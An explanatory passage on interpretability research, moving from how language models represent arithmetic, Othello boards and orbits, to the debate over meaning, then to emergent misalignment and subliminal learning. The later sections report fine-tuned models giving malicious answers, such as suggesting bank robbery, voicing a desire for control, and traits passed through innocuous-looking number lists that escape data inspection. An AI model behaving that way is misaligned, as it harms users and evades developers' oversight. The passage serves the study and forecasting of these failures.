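Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, while others go round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing real activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of their effect on the answer, so the models use this representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining two helices as the clock algorithm does, but they could not isolate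 the step that multiplies the sines and cosines. The evidence for the helix is therefore stronger than for the algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion after studying some of the same models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect usually gives the correct answer the highest score. In checkpoints of Pythia, such neurons already produced most of the correct answers early in training, whereas in grokking a general method replaces memorised answers late in training.

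The two accounts are partly compatible, since one mainly describes how models represent numbers and the other how neurons use them. Neurons that respond to a sum's rough size or last digit, like the features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, could depend on different coordinates of the helix. Beckmann and Queloz likewise argue that language models contain both general mechanisms and simpler heuristics.

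The accounts differ more in the errors they predict. A true addition algorithm should handle all sums in its range about equally well, whereas a collection of heuristics should fail on sums that few of them cover. We also have less reason to expect a single clean algorithm in a language model. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 sums thousands of times under strong weight decay, and it had nothing else to learn. Arithmetic is a tiny part of a language model's training data, so relying on rough rules that usually give the right answer may increase its overall prediction error very little.

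## Whether predicting sequences teaches what they are about

The network that learned clock arithmetic received only arbitrary symbols, but it learned to place them on circles, matching the structure of the arithmetic. It is much less clear whether a model trained on words can learn what the words are about. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text could teach a model this.

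They imagine two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends the kind of praise that B used to send after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

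The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
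4. Such a system therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

To support the third premise, Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, would have no way to learn what happens when a program runs. They concede that some of this code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, which they count as partial grounding. They exempt systems that learn from images or interaction with people.

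These exemptions apply to current assistants, whose post-training uses human ratings and program tests. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Assistants now give much better advice, but that doesn't refute the argument, because their developers trained them on more than form. To test the third premise, researchers need a model trained only on sequences, and they need complete knowledge of the world those sequences describe.

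### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, without the rules, the disc colours or any information about which squares are adjacent.

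The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at the best layer:

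| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network do better than a constant guess of "empty", which is wrong 47% of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The nonlinear probe evidently didn't compute the board state itself, or it would have done well on the untrained network too.

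To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then let the network continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, it made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59, so it must have been relying on the altered state. The board therefore carries content in the sense defined earlier for internal states.

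This weakens the third premise. The board determines which moves can come next, so a network that represents it can predict moves better, and training on form alone was enough to produce that representation. But the moves determine the board only up to a change of labels. If the players swapped colours and the four starting discs changed colour too, the lists of moves would be the same, so the network can't learn from them which player has the black discs. The lists also don't connect the network's states to physical discs. Bender and Koller could accept these results and still deny that the network has learned meaning. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the legal moves depend only on the board and on whose turn it is, whereas most texts leave out much of the situation they describe.

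### Why "mine" and "yours" worked better than "black" and "white"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes' high error rates, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form, came from the choice of labels. New linear probes on the same network classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. They reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the probes that used "black", "white" and "empty".

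Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever m × s = 1. A linear probe that has access to m and s can only compute a score of the form

am + bs + c

The disc is black if m and s are both 1 or both −1, and white if one is 1 and the other is −1. The two black scores add up to 2c, and so do the two white scores, so no choice of a, b and c can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can combine m and s in other ways.

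This also explains the 75% figure. On average, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be correct on about 76% of squares.

The "mine" and "yours" coding suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. It also made the board easy to edit. Adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors in the moves that followed. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

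A network can encode the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu reported in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, but only deeper networks use it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about halfway through a game, the eight-layer network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. It may use simpler methods in the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. But it still uses the board late in the game, because editing the encoded board then changed its predicted moves to match, with an average of 0.112 errors.

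### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from all the moves more or less in parallel. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

It seems to do so with many local rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues that found neurons that update the network's representation of the board after particular moves. One neuron fires if a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron sometimes fires by mistake, and later layers then correct the result. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics",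 though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more general algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh et al., 2025) later automated the search for such neurons and found that many followed compact rules. Changing these neurons altered the network's moves as expected, but they worked alongside more distributed computation.

The editing experiments show that the network uses a board, however it computes it, so people who take the local rules as evidence that it has no model of the game go too far. But the rules do limit what we can say the network has learned about Othello. It apparently had to learn separately many cases that someone who understands how discs get trapped could handle with one idea. Its small errors also add up. Cao and colleagues found that by move 58 it gives illegal moves 7.1% of its probability in total, even though its most likely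 move is nearly always legal.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network had learned by training it on something new. Their main example was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

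F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of coordinates. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics or only the shapes of orbits, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The test has four steps:

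1. Choose a description of the underlying state. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on that state.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers to new inputs. If the model generalises from the state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones.

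The orbit model did poorly. After training on 100 such datasets, its copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states. Vafa and colleagues then trained the model directly on forces, giving it 1% of the true force values along the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true state and copied from the two most similar examples, the search found Newton's law in all five. The training examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that already had the right state. The strange formulas aren't good evidence of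 laws stored in the model, because such a search will return some formula for almost any set of bad predictions.

One objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so a model can't learn the mass from coordinates. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known force values from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better.

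They applied the same test to Othello, using a larger transformer of their own and datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, the same as an untrained network. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which a network doesn't need to tell apart to predict legal moves.

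These results are compatible with the probes that read nearly every square, because a network can represent the board and still rely on other information about the moves when it learns a new task from 100 examples, particularly if the labels are random. Training on Othello helped a great deal on more natural tasks. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

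The training games matter too. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier work by Vafa's group found that a network trained on championship games sometimes predicts a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Othello-GPT trained on random games didn't have this problem. Strong players choose moves strategically, so the history of a championship game probably helps predict the next move in ways that a random game's history doesn't.

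### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the coordinates. Vafa's team divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It never learned this precisely. A linear probe recovered the bins' positions from their embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as blurred clusters. Because gravity depends on distance, these errors also keep the model from computing gravity accurately.

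Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't grow. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

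If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue in a straight line at constant speed. A network with only two positions has to work out the last term, which amounts to computing the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The network with 100 positions also made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this case, training for accuracy would favour Kepler's description over Newton's.

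This is a good explanation of why a network can predict orbits accurately without learning forces. It also suggests that "no world model" is the wrong description of such networks, since an ellipse is a correct and compact account of an orbit. But Liu and colleagues simplified the problem to one planet and a star of fixed mass, and they limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also relied on probes and didn't retrain their networks on a few force values, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

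In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Freitas (2026) found that TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, represents streets and intersections, tracks its position and uses a kind of compass towards its goal. Other researchers had interpreted its mistakes as evidence of an incoherent map, but Freitas traced them to interference between overlapping features for different intersections, which made the model lose track of its position. A model can therefore make mistakes because of a fault in how it uses a representation.

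### What would count as meaning

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have replied to the octopus argument in several ways, and each reply makes different experiments relevant.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise. They argue that a word doesn't need a link to an object to have meaning, since "unicorn" has a meaning although there are no unicorns. They think a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, which is how it relates to other concepts and what follows from it. They add that researchers can't determine whether a model has such concepts from its architecture, data and training objective. Researchers have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another, which makes interpretability central to the question.

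The best evidence for this view is that a single change inside a model can change the right inferences. When Anthropic researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, its answers about the capital, language and continent all changed. If each question used its own copy of the country, so that changing one answer left the others unchanged, that would count against the view. The orbit model's inconsistent forces are evidence that it had no single concept of force. Whether a model has ever received a photograph of France is irrelevant. Finding "France" in its activations with a probe is also irrelevant, because this doesn't show which inferences depend on that state.

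Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), agree that words need a link to the world to refer, but deny that each speaker has to establish it personally. They draw on the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because their community has used the word for those trees. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too. By this standard, the octopus might refer to coconuts even though it couldn't recognise one.

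Most interpretability results are irrelevant to this account. A model's link to elms doesn't depend on how clean its "elm" feature is, just as a student who gets the law of gravity wrong is still talking about gravity. It also doesn't matter how clearly Othello-GPT represents the board. The network trained on championship games arguably has the better claim to refer to real moves, although its board is harder to read. Internal evidence could matter if reference also requires something like an intention to use a word as others do. A state that led a model to treat an expert's correction as information about the same tree would then support the account. If an induction head had copied "elm" as it would any random token, that would be evidence against that use of the word referring to elms.

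Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a model could be about anything. Their answer, as Beckmann and Queloz summarise it, is that a state can acquire the function of representing something through a history of selection, and that training is a form of selection. This also explains how a model can be wrong. If a state's function is to represent bridges, activating for a tunnel is an error, not just another fact about when it activates.

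For this account, researchers need to show that training strengthened a state because it tracked something. Othello-GPT's board is a strong candidate, since it tracks the game and the network needs it to predict legal moves. The one-layer network's board can be read but isn't used, which counts against it having such a function. The extreme steering that made Claude call itself the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly irrelevant, because training can't have selected for an effect that never occurred during it. The hardest problem is deciding what training selected for. A "bridge" state might have the function of tracking bridges, or only text about them, and both would reduce the pretraining loss equally. Post-training that rewards true answers would give a better reason to think the state's function is to track bridges.

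Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if one feature connects many appearances of the same thing. They cite an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. State-of-the-world understanding requires connecting such features into facts and tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism, such as the angle circuit for modular addition, that replaces many separate facts.

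On this view, Othello-GPT can understand the state of a game well and its rules much less well. A mechanism that worked the same way everywhere on the board would be evidence of principled understanding. The rule for A4 is evidence against it, because it doesn't transfer to other rows. High accuracy alone isn't evidence either way, because local rules can produce it too. Finding a heuristic doesn't prove that a model lacks a general mechanism, since the two can coexist. This account fits the evidence better than a single verdict on whether models understand, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller on their own terms. They define understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, and a model could have all three kinds of understanding without doing that.

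## How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Commercial assistants are larger than the networks trained on sums, board games and orbits, and researchers don't know in advance, as they did with those networks, what a correct solution would look like. Developers often fine-tune an assistant by training it further on a small set of examples, usually to improve it at one task. The loss is computed only on those examples, so it doesn't determine how the model will respond to other prompts.

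In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

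Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed flawed code for teaching. That model hardly ever gave misaligned answers to the same questions. It had learned to write the same programs, so the flaws alone can't explain the harmful answers. The answers depended on whether the user had asked for the flaws or the code had hidden them.

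In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect well beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed about as much, so the effect can't come only from undoing that training.

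They also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A single score contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried. This suggested that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could easily strengthen.

### A direction for a kind of character

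Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten of these were especially effective at making the original model misaligned when added and at suppressing misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

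The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. Some of the reasoning models described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona before they answered.

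The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, where a model learns to represent what kind of person is writing or speaking because this helps it predict novels, forums and news reports. Sabotaged code is more probable if the writer is malicious, so strengthening the representation of a malicious writer lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The same representation also affects answers about money, health and ruling the world.

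Fine-tuning can reverse the change as easily as cause it. Misalignment in the insecure-code model fell to 0.1% after only 35 small updates on secure code, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This is easier to explain if the original training strengthened an existing state than if it rebuilt the model's values.

Later studies support the mechanism in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features. Fine-tuning had also weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. When they searched a million web documents for text related to the harmful features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

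Features found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might reflect its misalignment without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random sets of the same size. It also cites work from 2025 in which separately trained misaligned models ended up with nearly the same direction in their activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every fine-tuned model. Activations at those heads were only partly interchangeable between models, so the models share some of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

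A single direction also can't describe everything that changes. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could meet the training objective with a much narrower change. Suppose every training example gives bad medical advice, and let v be the direction for a malicious or careless adviser. These two changes to an activation h fit the examples equally well:

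broad: h′ = h + αv

narrow: h′ = h + α m(x) v

Here m(x) is 1 if the question x is about medicine and 0 otherwise. On the training examples m(x) is always 1, so the two versions have the same loss. The narrow version also requires the model to learn to compute m(x), which does not lower the loss on these examples.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach, as measured by its efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps the loss low when the weights are slightly disturbed. Similarly, weight decay in modular addition favoured the angle method over a lookup table because the angle method needed smaller weights, although in that case the favoured solution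 was the one researchers wanted.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and found no schedule that gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. They tested only one dataset this way, and other changes to training might work better.

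### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes a more general account. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

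The strictest version of this idea treats each example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw in the code. Three independent examples multiply the odds by 8,000, which makes them 8 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the odds stay about the same. The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, but it explains the teaching control well. Developers can use the same effect on purpose by rewriting training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting.

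The account also covers changes unrelated to harm. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to give the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century. A person who uses those names is more likely to be writing in that century. In another study that Marks and colleagues cite, Lu and colleagues found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people.

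Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and one of their experiments complicates it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model was continuing the user's text, not speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained version usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently changed how the model predicts events as well as how it plays the Assistant.

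### Evidence that doesn't fit so well

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did the highest-rated ones, though to a lesser degree. Highly rated chemistry answers don't obviously suggest a malicious character, so some of the change may come from forgetting, in which further training on any unusual data weakens what the model learned in safety training. OpenAI's correct synthetic answers had no such effect, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them itself and they differed less from its normal style.

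*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes a good test, which is to fine-tune a model on harmful examples while training it to keep answering questionnaires as its other characters normally would. If the Assistant still becomes harmful, the collapse isn't necessary for that change.

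The persona account also suggests that training models on more text about well-behaved AI should make them behave better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this reduced misalignment in ordinary use. But all four of its models, including the one trained on extra text about good AI, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

Many models may not be affected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and colleagues had reported misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion parameters,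 using datasets they had designed to produce the effect.

### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with the training data that causes emergent misalignment. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. They told a model in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on these lists without the instruction, and it also came to prefer owls.

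Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They kept only completions made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's standard system prompt. It reached 97.9% when they used a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing.

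*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. The effect occurs mainly when the student and the teacher, the model that wrote the lists, start from the same weights, so the numbers don't work as a code that any model could read. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters.

### What one gradient step guarantees

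Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, θ₀, and let the teacher make a small change Δ_T that gives it some trait. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on inputs that have nothing to do with the trait. If J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ_T. A student that takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves by

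Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. To see whether it has moved the same way as the teacher, we take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If both steps are small and the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls, the student's step can't increase that loss. The argument doesn't depend on the content of the inputs.

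For example, in a model with two parameters, let the teacher's change be (1, 2) and the derivatives of the unrelated output be (3, 1). The teacher's output rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If η is 0.1, training the student to match that output moves its parameters by 0.1 × 5 × (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this step with (1, 2) is 2.5, which is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction even though the output it matched is unrelated to the trait.

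Now suppose the student starts from different weights, where the derivatives of the same output are (−3, 1), and also has a gap of 5 to close. It moves by (−1.5, 0.5), which matches the output, but the dot product is −0.5, so the student has moved away from the teacher.

The theorem holds only if both models start at the same point or very close to it and the teacher stays close to its starting point, and it covers only one small step by the student. It also doesn't establish how large the effect is. The dot product could be too small to matter, and it is zero if the teacher's change didn't affect the chosen outputs.

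Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond the first step. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise, but it then classified 55% of real digits correctly, where chance is 10%. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so changing those layers to match the extra outputs also changed the digit outputs.

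The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of the steps, but it was almost perpendicular to the digit-recognition gradient, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the small part the two gradients shared at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many tiny pushes in the same direction caused the transfer. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that transfer in similar small networks weakens once the teacher has moved far from the shared start, as we would expect from a theorem about small changes.

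### How number lists work in language models

The owl experiment doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a system prompt changes the teacher's activations but not its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that a prompt about loving an animal causes in the residual stream. Adding this vector to an unprompted model was enough to produce number lists that passed on the preference, and removing it from a prompted teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as adding a constant to one of the model's layers, so the prompt acts much like a small change in the weights.

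During fine-tuning, the student learns a similar vector. Restoring the original model's activations along that one direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

This explains how numbers can carry a preference for cats. The vector makes the model more likely to talk about cats, but it also arbitrarily affects which digits the model writes. The student can imitate those side effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. The side effects differ between models. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, another open model, with its own animal and emotion vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with the same traits.

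In open models, the effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

The rank r limits how complicated the addition can be. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. With Qwen's standard system prompt, Nief and colleagues found that the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and had nearly vanished at rank 512. When they trained all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. For a student trained with the standard prompt, removing it also cut the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. Much of the learned preference was active only at the word "Qwen".

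The choice of optimiser matters too. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences, because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated each update. Adam is a common optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter, and it let the weak but consistent signal build up. The theorem guarantees the direction of a plain gradient step, but that was not enough to produce a visible effect in a language model.

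### Forecasting the effects before training

A model's internal features can show warning signs before ordinary tests detect a problem. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a model on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% incorrect answers, while the misalignment score was still zero. However, the researchers could detect this change only after fine-tuning the model.

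Other methods examine the data before training. One uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers can compare a training answer with the model's own answer along such a vector. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the model's character, and they include some that a language model reading the text would miss.

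Blank and colleagues could partly predict which preferences would pass through number lists. For 16 animals in Qwen, they measured how well the animal's vector worked when added to the model. This measure correlated at 0.752 with the trained student's preference for the animal. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all. But using this test requires knowing which preference to look for, and a developer who receives a list of numbers usually doesn't know that.

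Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast such effects from the data itself. They ran the training examples through the untrained model, averaged its activations, and added that average while asking the model about its preferences. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the same data. For Qwen3-14B, the results were mixed:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
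|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast correctly predicted an increase but missed most of it, and the New York forecast was badly wrong. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added vector and reported the best result, so the forecasts probably look better than they would if the researchers had chosen the strength without knowing the outcome.

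The largest test so far, in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery or deception. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will significantly increase one kind of failure. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

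Leading language models that simply read a sample of the data and made a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues did better with a system that combines four pieces of information:

- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes towards this failure, as judged by a language model that investigates the dataset
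- the strongest push towards any of the failures
- how often the model already fails in this way

This system scored 0.801 on new datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from. On a set where half the cases were failures, it was right 69.7% of the time. It relied mostly on the strongest push towards any failure, which fits the finding that narrow training often strengthens a broad character.

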